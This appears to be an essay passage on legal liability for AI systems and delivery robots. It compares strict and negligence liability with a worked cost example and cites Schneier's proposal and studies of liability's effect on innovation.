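Business groups argue that heavy liability keeps good products off the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief against making carmakers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The three states supporting Tesla argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society.

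This has a sound economic basis, because strict liability can make a safer technology more expensive than the one it replaces. Suppose vans delivering parcels in a city seriously injure ten pedestrians a year, robots doing the same work would injure four, and each injury costs €500,000. Under strict liability, the robots' makers would pay €2 million a year, with no credit for the six injuries avoided. The van firms pay only when their drivers are careless. If the drivers are careless in eight of the ten accidents, the firms pay €4 million, and the robots are still cheaper. But if the drivers are careless in only three, the firms pay €1.5 million, which is less than the robots' makers would pay. Legislators could correct this by making the van firms strictly liable as well, as Germany largely does for motor vehicles.

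The security expert Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that if a business is liable for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI system's, it has a reason to replace the employees even when the system does worse work. He would treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Liability would then push companies to reduce errors. It might also make some uses unprofitable, which would be a loss only if the product did more good than harm. Under this approach, an employer that replaced a van driver with a robot would remain liable for bad driving, provided courts judged the robot's driving by the standard of a careful person.

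Older evidence gives both sides some support. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that after liability risk surged for American suppliers of plastics for medical implants, invention of new implants fell considerably, but the suppliers' own inventing did not. This supports exemptions like the EU's for component makers. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers did more research when liability costs were moderate, and less only when they were very high. If AI developers respond the same way, the size of awards will matter more to them than whether a claimant has to prove carelessness.
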